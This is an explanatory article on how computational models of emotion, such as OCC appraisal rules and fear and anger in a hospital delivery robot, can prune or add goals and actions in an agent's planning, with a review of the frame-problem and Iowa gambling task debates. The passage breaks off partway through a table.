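# Emotions in artificial agents: how they narrow the choice of goals and actions, and how to keep them from producing harmful goals

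## What an emotion is in an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do and does it. An emotion in such an agent is an internal state that arises when the agent evaluates an event against its goals and that changes how it processes information afterwards. Researchers have written computational models of these states since the early 1990s, mostly drawing on psychological research on human emotion.

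*A formal model of emotion triggers* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2012) lists three motives for modeling emotions in artificial agents. Emotions can make robots more believable to the people who interact with them, and they can make models of human decision-making more accurate. The third motive comes from neurology, where people who no longer experience emotions, for instance after certain brain damage, have been found to have trouble telling important details from irrelevant ones and to keep making bad decisions. To be believable, a robot only has to appear to have emotions, but the neurological finding suggests that emotion plays a part in making decisions.

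### The parts of an agent

A delivery robot in a hospital must carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward by three o'clock without touching anyone on the way. Halfway there, a person standing in the corridor blocks its path.

The robot's *beliefs* are what it holds to be true, such as the map, its own position, the time, and whether somebody is in the way. Its *goals* are the states of the world it works to bring about, here an on-time delivery and no contact with people. An *action* is a single thing it can do, such as waiting, turning round or playing a recorded request to pass. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that should reach a goal. Many times a second, the robot repeats a cycle of sensing, updating its beliefs, choosing among the available goals and plans, and acting.

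Much of the work on emotional agents starts from the belief–desire–intention (BDI) design, in which a desire is a state the agent would like to see and an intention is one it has committed itself to. Pereira, Oliveira and Moreira, in *Formal Modelling of Emotions in BDI Agents*, add emotions as a further influence on the agent's reasoning. This addition has some basis in psychology. Reisenzein (2009) points out that one family of psychological theories explains emotions in terms of beliefs and desires, the same terms used in the philosophy of action that inspired BDI agents. On these theories, a robot that already has beliefs and goals has most of what it needs for an emotion.

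The choice itself has a standard mathematical form. Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless?*, describe a decision by four parts: what the agent believes about the present state of the world, expressed as probabilities; the set *A* of actions it could take; a projection that gives the probability of each outcome *s* of each action *a*; and a utility function *U* that assigns every outcome a number for its worth. The rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility:

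*a\** = the *a* in *A* that maximises Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) · *U*(*s*)

For the robot, *A* might contain six actions: wait, ask the person to move, take the long way through the next wing, call a nurse, go back to the pharmacy, or squeeze past. Working out the sum for each is easy enough here, but it takes much more computation once the robot has to predict what several people will do next. Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz suggest that emotional states could keep that computation manageable.

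### Function, expression and feeling

The survey *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial emotion as the technical integration of emotion states into an AI system's internal representations and decisions, which does not directly imply human-like feeling. Emotion serves as biological inspiration, much as the brain did for artificial neural networks. This kind of definition is functional, meaning that a state counts as an emotion because of what triggers it and what it changes.

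An emotion is triggered by an *appraisal*, in which the agent evaluates how an event affects its goals, what caused the event and what it can do about it. The psychologist Richard Lazarus, whose theory many engineers have adopted, distinguished appraisal from knowledge. *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (Lazarus, 1991) argues that knowing the facts does not produce an emotion unless there is a personal stake in the outcome. For example, a robot parked at its charger may detect someone standing in the corridor and simply know that the person is there. If the robot has twelve minutes left to deliver medicine, it also appraises that fact.

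Expression is a separate matter, and it is easy to mistake for the thing itself. Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey (2019), in *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions*, had 117 people play 25 rounds of a coin game against Aria, a virtual woman with a moving face. In one condition an appraisal of the game produced her emotions; in another the program picked them at random; in a third she showed none. Players rated the appraising Aria as more human than the other versions. But the random Aria also smiled and frowned, with no appraisal behind it, so a face on its own is poor evidence that an agent has an emotion in the functional sense. (Lazarus makes a similar point about babies, whose earliest smiles may have little to do with emotion.)

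Conversely, Li and colleagues describe iCub robots with battery sensors that move more cautiously and cut back on some behaviours as their power runs down, although no programmer labelled anything as anxiety. Whether this is an emotion depends on whether the robot appraises its situation, which means working out that an empty battery threatens its task and changing course for that reason. Merely slowing down whenever the battery reading falls is a reflex.

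The functional definition leaves open whether an artificial agent feels anything. The technical literature can mislead on this point because it uses "experience" in a sense that doesn't require feeling. For Steunebrink and colleagues, an agent experiences an emotion if an event triggered it earlier and its intensity is still above zero. In a robot, that intensity is a stored number. A machine also doesn't need a racing heart to tell one emotion from another. In *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, Clore and Ortony (2013) hold that the situations emotions signify distinguish them more readily than patterns of bodily response do.

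### One episode in three stages

In *Functionalist Emotion Model in Artificial General Intelligence*, a dissertation on adding emotions to a reasoning system, Li (2021) divides an emotional episode into appraisal, cognitive regulation (roughly, a change in internal processing) and coping. Li credits this division to Lazarus and to Nancy Stein and her co-authors. The blocked corridor example includes all three parts.

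The robot's sensors detect an obstacle. Appraisal starts with relevance, which is whether the event affects a goal. The obstacle is relevant because the planned route runs through it. Valence is whether the event is good or bad for the goal, and here it is bad. Intensity depends on how much the event harms the goal, so a projected delay of six minutes produces a higher intensity than one of thirty seconds. In Li's account, intensity also rises as a future event draws nearer.

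Some of the best evidence that the evaluation of an event matters, and not just the event itself, comes from experiments that Lazarus (1993) reviews in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*. His group showed people films, including one about bloody workshop accidents, and recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Viewers saw the same film but heard different recorded introductions beforehand. Introductions that denied any real harm or invited a detached view markedly lowered stress reactions compared with a control group, while one that dwelt on the threat raised them. The experiments studied people, not robots, but the result is why designers put their effort into the appraisal rules instead of writing a fixed response to every event.

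The robot's internal processing now changes. It devotes more computation to the person and the clock, suspends a background job such as updating its map, and considers fewer plans. Li's own example is a hungry knight escorting a doctor through a forest. When a wolf leaps out, fear makes the knight immediately stop eating and turn his attention to the wolf, before he has to decide whether to fight or ride away.

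Coping is what the agent does about the situation. Lazarus distinguishes problem-focused coping, which changes the circumstances, from emotion-focused coping, which changes how one attends to them or interprets them. If the robot asks the person to step aside or takes a longer route, its coping is problem-focused. If it checks the ward's schedule and finds that nobody needs the medicine until four, its coping is emotion-focused, because the corridor is still blocked but the robot no longer interprets this as a threat. This helps when the new interpretation is correct, but it can also go wrong, as it does in people. Lazarus notes that mentally distancing oneself from an exam helps a student who can only wait for the grades but harms one who still has to study. Similarly, a robot that lowered its alarm by revising its estimate of the deadline without new information would still deliver the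 medicine late.

The episode can continue, since Lazarus describes each emotion as feeding into the next appraisal. If the person ignores the robot's request, the robot evaluates this new event while already in a state of fear.

Steunebrink and colleagues divide the process differently, into appraisal, experience and regulation. They use "regulation" to mean what an agent does to manage its emotions, such as seeking out situations that trigger pleasant ones. This kind of regulation changes the emotion's intensity or the appraisal behind it. Li's cognitive regulation is closer to the emotion's effect on everything else.

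### Telling fear, anger, guilt and joy apart

To program emotions into an agent, an engineer needs precise conditions for when each one occurs. The usual source is the OCC model, named after the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who published it in 1988. It sorts 22 types of emotion by what the agent is reacting to. The agent judges the consequences of events as desirable or undesirable given its *goals*, actions as praiseworthy or blameworthy given its *standards*, and objects as appealing or unappealing given its *attitudes*. Steunebrink and colleagues expressed these conditions in formal logic.

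| Emotion | Condition | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | A desirable consequence that is actual | The medicine reaches the ward on time |
| Fear | An undesirable consequence that is in prospect | The robot predicts that it will be late |
| Distress | An undesirable consequence that is actual | Three o'clock has passed |
| Reproach | A blameworthy action by someone else | The person hears the request and stays put |
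| Anger | Reproach about an action, plus distress about a related consequence | The robot blames the person for the missed deadline |
| Remorse | Shame about one's own action, plus distress about a related consequence | The robot squeezed past and knocked over a drip stand |

The same blocked corridor can produce fear or anger in the robot, depending on how the robot appraises it. Fear requires only a bad outcome that is still ahead or still uncertain. Nobody has to be at fault, so a fallen ceiling panel can cause fear just as a person can. Anger requires that an outcome has already gone wrong, that someone else's action broke one of the robot's standards, and that the robot blames that party for the outcome. *Blame* is the agent's judgement that another party caused a goal to fail.

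The scheme has no separate entry for guilt. Shame and remorse come closest, and remorse fits better because it includes the damage done. Guilt does appear in other theories. Roseman's 1979 chart, which Roseman, Spindel and Jose reproduce, puts guilt under events one causes oneself and anger under events that others cause. Lazarus ties guilt to having broken a moral rule.

In this scheme, emotions attach to particular events and actions, so a robot that is angry about one thing may be pleased about another. An agent can also treat others as part of a "cognitive unit" with itself, as a mother does when she is proud of her son. If the obstacle were a second delivery robot from the same fleet, the first might register shame instead of reproach, depending on whether its designer had it treat the other robot as part of its unit. An emotion's trigger lasts an instant, but its intensity fades over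 time, so the robot can still be angry at the person after the person has walked away.

Programmers often replace the logic with numbers. A table from DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, codes desirability from −1 to 1 and agency as "self" or "other", and it yields hope when a good future event has a likelihood above 0.5. This is convenient, but somebody still has to decide what makes an action blameworthy, and theories disagree about this. Lazarus argues that people blame someone for harm, and get angry at them, only if they think that person could have refrained from it. He calls this position somewhat controversial and concedes that research had not settled it. In the OCC scheme, as Steunebrink and colleagues read it, responsibility affects only how blameworthy an action is and is not a separate condition for anger.

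Suppose the person in the corridor is a patient who has fainted. If the designer has coded "blameworthy" as "broke the rule about keeping corridors clear", the robot will be angry at an unconscious patient. Lazarus's extra condition, that the person could have acted otherwise, would prevent this. But his full account is hard to program because he describes the core of anger as "a demeaning offense against me and mine", and a delivery robot has no self-esteem to injure. Using his condition but leaving out self-esteem seems the sensible compromise.

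### What an emotion can do to a choice

Go back to the robot's six options and the utility function that ranks them. An emotion can interfere with the choice in three ways.

An emotion can remove candidates, meaning goals or actions the robot could still have chosen. Fear of hitting the person removes "squeeze past" before the robot has calculated anything about it. Removing a candidate before fully evaluating it is called *pruning*. Whole goals can be removed in the same way. EMA, a model included in the survey by Li and colleagues, continually updates appraisals that lead an agent to maintain, adjust or abandon a goal.

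An emotion can *reweight* candidates, so that all of them stay available but some count for more. Lowering a candidate's weight without removing it is called *soft pruning*. The same survey describes NEMO, a framework for robots that assist people in healthcare and education. Its emotion selector changes the order in which the robot carries out its subtasks.

An emotion can also add a goal the agent did not have before, called an *emotion-generated goal*. Aristotle's definition of anger, which Lazarus quotes, includes "a desire or impulse for revenge." Lazarus also cites research on married couples by Lothar Laux and Hannelore Weber, who found that partners in an angry exchange tried harder to repair their wounded self-esteem, partly by attacking the other, while partners who faced a shared worry tried harder to reassure each other.

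Removing and reweighting can both do damage. If fear removes "call a nurse", the patient who fainted stays on the floor, and if the weight on punctuality becomes high enough, the robot may push past someone. But in both cases the robot still chooses among actions it already had, to serve goals its designer gave it. The designer can list what an emotion can remove and limit the weights.

An added goal changes *U* itself. A state of the world that was worth nothing to the robot a moment ago, such as the person being worse off, now has a positive value, and the planner will use everything the robot knows about the building and the people in it to search for ways to reach that state. An inspector who reads the designer's list of goals before the robot goes into service will not find this goal, because it is created only when a rule fires and fills in the name of whoever the robot blames. Emotion-generated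 goals therefore need a separate check.

Emotion-generated goals can be good. Remorse might give the robot a goal to report the fallen drip stand, which a hospital would welcome. Some new aims that arise during an emotional episode are only means to an existing goal, such as getting a person to step aside so that the robot can deliver the medicine. The test is whether the robot would still pursue the aim if the medicine had already arrived. It would then have no further reason to move the person, but if it still had a reason to punish the person for the delay, the anger would have given it a goal separate from the delivery.

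## Whether an agent needs emotions to narrow its search

An emotion can remove a useful action or create a goal that nobody wants, so a designer should first ask whether the agent needs one. The usual argument for building one is that it reduces computation. Suppose each of the delivery robot's six actions could turn out in five ways. The robot then has 30 possibilities to evaluate when it looks one step ahead, and 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, when it looks three steps ahead. If fear removes half of the actions at every step, 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, remain, an eighth of the original number. In general, an agent that keeps a fraction *f* of its options at each step reduces a search *d* steps deep to *f* to the power *d* of its original size.

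Narrowing the search helps only if choosing which options to remove takes less work than evaluating them, and if the best action usually remains. Since the 1960s, some philosophers and scientists have argued that emotions narrow people's options in this way.

### The frame problem

Much of the argument draws on the *frame problem*, a puzzle from early AI research. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that a program reasoning in formal logic has to work out what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives the example of a phone call. Logic alone doesn't rule out that dialling a number changes the number, so the program needs an extra statement saying that it doesn't, and more statements for everything else that dialling leaves unchanged. Logicians have since largely solved the problem by formalising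 the assumption that things stay the same unless something acts on them.

Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor saw a wider problem behind the technical one. An agent that knows a great deal has to use the few facts that matter and ignore the rest, but it is unclear how it can tell that a fact is irrelevant without first looking it up. In one of Dennett's stories, a robot faced with a ticking bomb wastes its remaining time going through everything it knows.

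In *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, Ransom follows the philosopher Michael Wheeler in separating two versions of this difficulty. In the within-context problem, the agent knows what kind of situation it is in and must pick out the actions and consequences worth considering. In the between-context problem, it must work out what kind of situation it is in. A delivery robot that has correctly recognised a blocked corridor faces only the within-context problem. If a person who has fainted is blocking the corridor, the robot must also recognise that the delivery has turned into a medical emergency, and skill at planning routes won't help it do that.

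Dylan Evans, the philosopher who proposed the "search hypothesis of emotion", considers the frame problem a red herring in this debate, and he avoids the term because people disagree about what the problem is. He asks instead how an agent knows when to stop listing the possible consequences of an action, which he calls the *search problem*. This is only half of the within-context problem, as Ransom notes, so Evans's change of terms also narrows his claim. An agent with a perfect rule for when to stop could still consider the wrong actions or misread the situation.

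### From interrupts to a search hypothesis

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1967 that emotions work as interrupts. A processor that does one thing at a time but has several goals needs a way to drop its current task when something urgent comes up. If a child runs out of a side room while the robot is updating its map, the robot can't wait for the update to finish. Ransom credits Simon with bringing emotion into the study of human thinking but says his proposal didn't directly address the frame problem. An interrupt stops the current task, but something else still has to select what the agent considers next.

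Ronald de Sousa tried to fill that gap in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). "No logic determines salience," he wrote, meaning that reasoning can't settle by itself what an agent should notice. In *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, Majeed finds three grounds for this in de Sousa's discussion. Checking every stored fact for relevance would take too much effort. Even an agent capable of it would often run out of time. And infinitely many conclusions may follow from those facts, in which case no agent could check them all. De Sousa proposed that emotions make certain features stand out before any reasoning begins.

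De Sousa compared this to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. What the viewer knows doesn't affect the visual processing, and cognitive scientists call a process like this *informationally encapsulated*. Such a process can be fast because it uses little information. De Sousa thought that emotions temporarily imitate this encapsulation. They don't have to be innate to do so, since people learn what to fear or resent from typical situations in childhood, and later from stories and culture. Seager gives the example of a pilot who has learned to feel terror at a red light on the dashboard.

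The neurologist Antonio Damasio became interested in the question through his patients. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had damage to the front of his brain after surgery and would laboriously weigh the pros and cons of possible dates for his next appointment. In 1994 Damasio proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis*, according to which thinking of an option that has turned out badly before brings back an unpleasant bodily feeling. This feeling marks the option as bad and may remove it before the person deliberates about it. A pleasant feeling draws attention to an option in the same way.

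Majeed shows in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?* that de Sousa and Damasio were trying to solve different problems, although people often treat their proposals as the same. De Sousa thinks a decision without emotion is practically impossible because there is always too much to consider, while Damasio thinks many such decisions are possible but slow, and that the delays add up. Elliot, for example, could eventually have settled on a date, but he managed his time at work so badly that he couldn't hold a regular job. If de Sousa is right, every capable agent needs something like an emotion, whereas Damasio's problem gives a designer a reason to build one only where slow decisions are a serious drawback.

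Evans claims that emotions supply two things an agent needs to limit its search, a *search strategy* and a *test*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described problem-solving as the growth of a tree, with possible actions on the first level, their consequences on the second, the consequences of those on the third, and so on. The search strategy keeps the tree small by selecting which branch to extend next, and the test does so by determining whether the result is good enough to stop.

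Under this test, the agent drops an action if its consequences have a sufficiently negative valence and chooses it if they are sufficiently positive. Evans doesn't say what counts as sufficient. Ransom suggests that the importance of the problem could set the threshold, and that the strength of the agent's feelings could stand in for importance. In a robot, the intensity of its emotions would then determine how good a plan must be before the robot stops looking for a better one.

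The search strategy is harder, and Evans gives no account of it. Ransom suggests on his behalf that the agent extend the most emotionally salient option first and, if no option stands out, extend them all by one level. But this works only for options that already have an emotional mark from earlier experience. To get a valence for an unfamiliar option, the agent would have to examine its consequences, which is the work that the emotion was supposed to save.

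There are two ways to read the search hypothesis. It could be a definition, on which an emotion simply is whatever narrows a search, or it could describe what emotions typically do. Evans chose the second reading, with good reason. On the first, any chess program that discards bad moves would have emotions, and a state of joy that narrowed nothing would not be one. He added that nobody can evaluate the hypothesis without also saying what emotions are. For an artificial agent, the functional definition does that job. (In an earlier thesis, Evans (2000), in *Rethinking Emotion*, had called his own view "the interruption theory" and argued that designing artificial minds is a good way to understand natural ones.)

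### The Iowa gambling task

The best-known evidence for Damasio's version comes from a card game. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave each player $2,000 in play money and four decks. Every card paid something, and some also carried a penalty. The players knew that they should make as much profit as possible and could switch decks whenever they liked. They did not know the payoffs, or that the game would end after 100 cards.

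| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The seven patients, including a man known as E.V.R., had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients make poor decisions about their own lives despite normal intelligence. E.V.R. scored perfectly on a standard card-sorting test, and when someone described social and ethical problems to him, he solved them as well as other people did. The researchers compared the seven patients with 44 healthy people and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

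Healthy players tried all four decks, drew repeatedly from A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. The patients with damage elsewhere did just as well. E.V.R. and the patients like him started the same way but kept going back to A and B, and the difference between them and the healthy players was far too large to be due to chance. E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, although a small group of healthy players improved with repetition. After a heavy loss he avoided the deck, as healthy players did, but he returned to it within a few cards.

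Bechara and colleagues also reversed the game so that the penalties came at once and the rewards later. The patients again chose based on the immediate result, which suggested that they were insensitive to the future rather than greedy for rewards or indifferent to losses. The researchers proposed that the patients might be unable to hold a future outcome in mind long enough to reason about it, or that they might picture it clearly but without any feeling that marked it as good or bad. Preliminary results favoured the second explanation, or a combination of the two.

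In a second experiment, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, 1997) measured the feeling more directly by recording skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They also asked players what they knew about the game. Healthy players began to make good choices before they could explain the better strategy, and they showed a skin response before drawing from a risky deck. Patients with ventromedial damage reacted to wins and losses but did not develop this early response. The researchers concluded that an unconscious bias comes before explicit reasoning, and that without it, explicit knowledge may not be enough to produce good choices.

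Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim that feeling comes before knowledge. They questioned healthy players more carefully and found that the players knew much more about the decks than the 1997 experiment had suggested. If players know which decks are better when they start to prefer them, that knowledge could explain the preference, and the skin response might be a by-product. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this work had repeated only part of their experiment, without patients or skin conductance measurements. Their reply is partly fair, because questioning healthy people can't explain why the patients fail, but the claim that feeling comes first is still much weaker than it was.

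The patients' failure has other possible causes too. According to the schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its single penalty on the ninth card. Anyone who samples it early learns to like it and must later unlearn this, so a patient who has trouble changing a learned preference would do badly even with normal emotions. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists later reports of poor play after damage to several other regions, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which matters for working memory. But some of the comparison patients who played well in 1994 had damage in that region, so the evidence about it is mixed.

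A more basic problem with this evidence, for someone designing an agent, is that the player can see all four of the game's options, so there is nothing to search. A program with no emotions could draw ten cards from each deck, which would leave it exactly even, and work out the four averages. It could then spend the other 60 draws on C and D and finish $1,500 ahead. The experiments may show that people use feelings to learn the value of options, but not that feelings pick a handful of options out of thousands, as the search hypothesis requires.

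### What an emotion cannot select

The philosophers Stefan Linquist and Jordan Bartol found that Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis combines several hypotheses. As Ransom summarises their analysis, somatic markers could contribute at five stages of a decision: recognising that a decision is necessary, generating options, deliberating about them, ranking them, and carrying out the choice. Most interest in emotion and search concerns generating options and deliberating. Majeed reports that Linquist and Bartol used experimental evidence to challenge the role of emotion at these two stages, but found that emotion could help explain how people notice that they must decide and how they follow through. This role is closer to that of Simon's interrupts.

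Ransom argues that an agent can't rely on emotion even to recognise that it needs to make a decision. Most things have no fixed valence. A knife is useful while someone is making supper and frightening in a threat, and the prospect of an exam feels different to a student who has studied. To react with the right emotion, the agent must already know which situation it is in, so something other than the emotion must solve the hard part of the problem, which is identifying the situation. A possible counterexample is a rabbit that flees from a hawk, since it needs no context to be afraid. Ransom answers that few things are as consistently bad for people as hawks are for rabbits, and that running away by reflex isn't the flexible intelligence that the frame problem is about.

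The philosopher Karen Jones argued that emotions can't be both quick and smart. If they ignore what the agent knows, they will misfire in a complicated social world, and if they take it into account, they will be slow. In defense of emotion, Majeed replies that a process can ignore outside information while it runs and still learn between runs. A hospital robot could use a fixed list of alarming situations during the day and revise it every night from its logs. Its fear would be as fast as a reflex, but the list would reflect months of experience in that hospital, including the fact that people lying on the floor usually need help.

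This seems right for situations that resemble earlier ones. Majeed concedes that it fails for genuinely new ones, where the agent must think slowly about everything it knows. It also doesn't fully answer Ransom. The nightly revision has to sort situations into kinds, and that sorting solves the between-context problem through a learning method, not through fear. Seager, who defends de Sousa, admits that it is "a big assumption" that emotions direct attention to what is truly relevant. So a designer should expect to build situation recognition separately, because if the robot classifies the fainted patient as an obstacle, adding fear will only make it act on that mistake faster.

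Ransom accepts that emotions help narrow the options within a context but denies that they can do so alone. Resources, habits and background knowledge rule out many options first. Most people never consider commuting by private helicopter, even if they would enjoy it. Many decisions involve no feeling strong enough to favor one option over another, and abstract questions about what to believe seem to involve even less feeling. Valence is also an unreliable guide to action, since people seek out frightening films and refuse cigarettes they would enjoy.

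The patients provide some of Ransom's evidence, because they handle practical and moral problems well in the laboratory. But in a problem that an experimenter reads aloud, the situation is already identified and most of the irrelevant facts are left out. The patients struggle in daily life, where nobody does this for them. A robot on an assembly line is like a patient in the laboratory because its designer has framed every problem in advance, so it probably needs emotion no more than E.V.R. did in the laboratory.

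Yaniv Hanoch accepts that emotions aid reasoning, but in *One theory to fit them all*, his reply to Evans, he questions whether a single search theory can account for all of them. This matters in practice because the robot's emotions affect its search differently. Fear of a collision removes actions from the search. Remorse over the fallen drip stand might add a goal to report it, which makes the search larger. Joy at a punctual delivery may not affect the search. Evidence that fear saves computation is therefore not a reason to build anger, so a designer has to justify each emotion separately.

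Hanoch also suggests that Evans should have called his idea the search hypothesis of *feeling*. If he is right, the evidence from people applies poorly to machines, because Damasio's markers are felt changes in the body, while a robot's fear is a stored number. A defender can plausibly answer that a number attached to an option could remove it just as a feeling does. But this answer gives up some of the support from the human evidence, because programmers can attach numbers to options without talking about emotion.

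### How the same restriction helps and harms

If an emotion does narrow the search and usually keeps the right options, Majeed and de Sousa disagree about what encapsulation contributes. An emotion is encapsulated if it doesn't take the agent's other knowledge into account. Majeed argues that emotions make things salient by marking them as good or bad, which they can do whether or not they are encapsulated. In his view, encapsulation saves some time and effort, though less than one might expect, and mainly serves to stop the agent's beliefs from overriding the emotion.

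Majeed gives the example of a woman who believes that a good life consists in appreciating beauty. As she walks down a dark alley, she notices the reflection of a streetlamp on the wet pavement. Then she hears an unfamiliar noise, and fear turns her attention to it regardless of her philosophy. Emotions' ability to override beliefs protects her here, but it also explains why someone keeps fearing a neighbour's dog after judging it harmless, and why a person who learned to be jealous at the slightest sign of infidelity can't stop even when the jealousy is ruining the relationship.

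Designers have more freedom than evolution did to choose which restrictions later reasoning may lift. It makes sense to make the restriction on contact with people permanent, so that the robot can't restore "squeeze past" to save time. But if fear of being late has removed "call a nurse", and the robot then notices that the person isn't moving, it must be able to restore that option. Permanently removing it would be like giving the robot a phobia, so the fear could instead lower the option's weight, which would leave it available.

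Encapsulation restricts the stored knowledge that a process can use but, as Majeed points out, it does not restrict what comes in through the senses. A robot that receives more camera images than it can process also needs a filter on its input.

### Pruning without emotion

Programs were narrowing their searches before anyone proposed using emotions to do this. The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1959, compared the present state with the goal and looked for actions that would reduce the difference. This method is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that is fast and usually good enough. Chess programs use a stricter method called alpha–beta pruning, which abandons a line of play as soon as the program can prove that the opponent has a reply that makes the line worse than one already found. Pruning never discards the best move within the depth searched. An emotion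 can't guarantee this, because it removes options without proof.

A *learned value function* estimates from experience how good a situation is, so that a program doesn't have to follow every consequence to the end. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined one neural network that proposed promising moves with another that estimated who was winning. These networks correspond closely to the search strategy and the test in Evans's account, including the part he left unexplained, and AlphaGo didn't need emotions to use them. To avoid searching for too long, a program can keep the best plan it has found so far and carry it out when a timer runs down, which would have settled Elliot's appointment.

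These methods weaken the claim that an agent *needs* emotions. Ransom concludes that emotions are at best one heuristic among many. Defenders can object that an agent with many heuristics has to recognise which one suits the present case. As Seager explains, a general search for the right heuristic leads back to the same explosion of possibilities. This is a good objection to heuristics as a complete solution, but it applies equally to emotions, since an agent with a dozen emotions also has to trigger the right one.

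Emotions can still add something to a value function, which usually only estimates the worth of the options in front of the agent. An emotion starts when the agent appraises an event against all of its goals, even if the event has nothing to do with the current task. The emotion can then interrupt the task, move computation elsewhere, and change how long the agent deliberates, and these effects can last until the emotion fades. When the child runs into the corridor, the robot's route planner may be comparing two lifts, and even accurate estimates of both won't help the robot respond to the child.

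An engineer could build all of this from separate parts: a collision alarm, a priority list for goals, a timer and a rule for when to relax. If the parts share one state that comes from appraisal and fades over time, the result already meets the functional definition of an emotion, even if the engineer doesn't call it one. The designer is therefore choosing whether one shared state should coordinate these changes. A shared state prevents the planner from continuing at its usual pace when the alarm signals that a quick reaction is needed, but it also means that a single mistaken appraisal distorts everything at once.

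### When to build one

The decision comes down to a comparison. Let *S* be the value of the time and computation that pruning saves, *A* the cost of the appraisal, *p* the probability that pruning removes the best action, and *L* the loss when it does. All four need the same units, such as the utility that the robot already assigns to outcomes. Pruning by emotion is worthwhile when

*S* > *A* + *p* · *L*

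If the robot is half a second from hitting someone, *S* is very large, because even a perfect plan is worthless if it arrives a second later. *L* is small, because stopping is rarely a serious mistake. If the robot is instead six minutes behind schedule, it has time to think for four more seconds, so *S* is tiny. *L* now includes the chance of driving round a patient who needs a doctor. The robot therefore has good reason to let fear of a collision prune its options, but hardly any reason to let fear of lateness do so.

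Deadlines raise *S*, and so do goals that compete for the same processor. An agent with a single goal has nothing to switch to, so a value function or a heuristic will normally serve it better than an emotion. Emotions are more useful when events are unforeseen, because an engineer can't write a separate alarm for each event but can write an appraisal that checks whether any event threatens a goal. If events are so unfamiliar that the appraisal is guesswork, however, *p* rises and emotions become less useful. Conditions are most favourable when the agent can't predict which event will come next but has met events of that kind before.

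False alarms need a separate estimate, because an interrupt that fires too often wastes time and also leads people to switch it off. Seager describes an experimental Uber car that killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. The human safety driver was distracted, and although the car's software called for emergency braking at the last moment, that function had been disabled because it often triggered without good reason, for instance at a plastic bag.

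Even when every condition is favourable, the argument from search supports only emotions that remove or reweight goals and actions the agent already has. Letting an emotion such as anger create goals needs a different justification, because each new goal gives the agent more plans to consider.

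## Building an emotion that prunes goals and actions

A planner works through an agent's goals, the actions that might serve them, and the consequences of those actions. An emotion can prune at any of these stages, and the stage determines how much computation the agent saves and what it can lose.

### Which cuts save the most

Suppose the delivery robot now has five goals: deliver the medicine, avoid contact with people, recharge, update its map, and collect empty trays. It can take eight actions, the six it had before plus slowing down and sounding a chime. If it plans four steps ahead, it has 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096, sequences of actions to consider for each goal, and 20,480 in all.

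Then someone steps into the corridor. Fear narrows the robot's goals to one, avoiding contact, and its actions to three: waiting, slowing down, and asking the person to move. That leaves 81 four-action sequences (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If each takes a millisecond to evaluate, the robot decides in less than a tenth of a second instead of 20 seconds.

Most of this saving comes from cutting actions. Dropping four of the five goals divides the search by 5, however far ahead the robot plans, while dropping five of the eight actions divides it by 8/3 at each step, or by about 51 over four steps. If the emotion cut only goals, the robot would still have to search 4,096 sequences, which would take four seconds, and it might hit the person in that time.

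However, pruning may remove the best plan. Suppose that it keeps the best action with probability 0.95 at each of four steps, independently of the other steps. The probability of keeping the best plan is then 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so the robot loses it almost one time in five. This may not matter much if the second-best plan is nearly as good, for instance if the robot waits when it could have slowed down.

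The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. A robot that mistakes a fainted patient for an obstacle will probably make the same mistake at all four steps. If a single appraisal decides every step, the best plan's chance of surviving rises to 0.95. But in the other 5 per cent of cases, planning again after each step won't help, because the robot will keep removing "call a nurse" for the same reason.

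### Four emotions that limit an agent's choices

Some of the most precise designs come from logic. In *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2007) argue that a model of human emotions can reduce the *nondeterminism* in an agent's decisions, meaning the freedom left when its rules allow several next steps. At a given moment, a BDI agent's rules may allow it to continue a plan, switch to another, revise one that is going badly, or make a new one, and the programmer has to decide how it chooses among them.

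At the 2010 AAMAS, a leading conference on autonomous agents, the same three researchers presented a formalisation in which hope, fear, joy and distress limit an agent's choices in each state. In the dissertation *The logical structure of emotions*, Steunebrink (2010) describes human emotions as "pruning unpromising directions of reasoning" and points out that artificial agents also have to act intelligently with limited resources.

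The four emotions come from the OCC model. In this logic, an event occurs when a goal, or part of one, is achieved or undermined. The table applies the conditions to the delivery robot, and its last column gives a restriction that a programmer could attach to each emotion.

| Emotion | Eliciting condition | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | The robot has a plan that it believes could achieve a goal | Searching for other plans for that goal |
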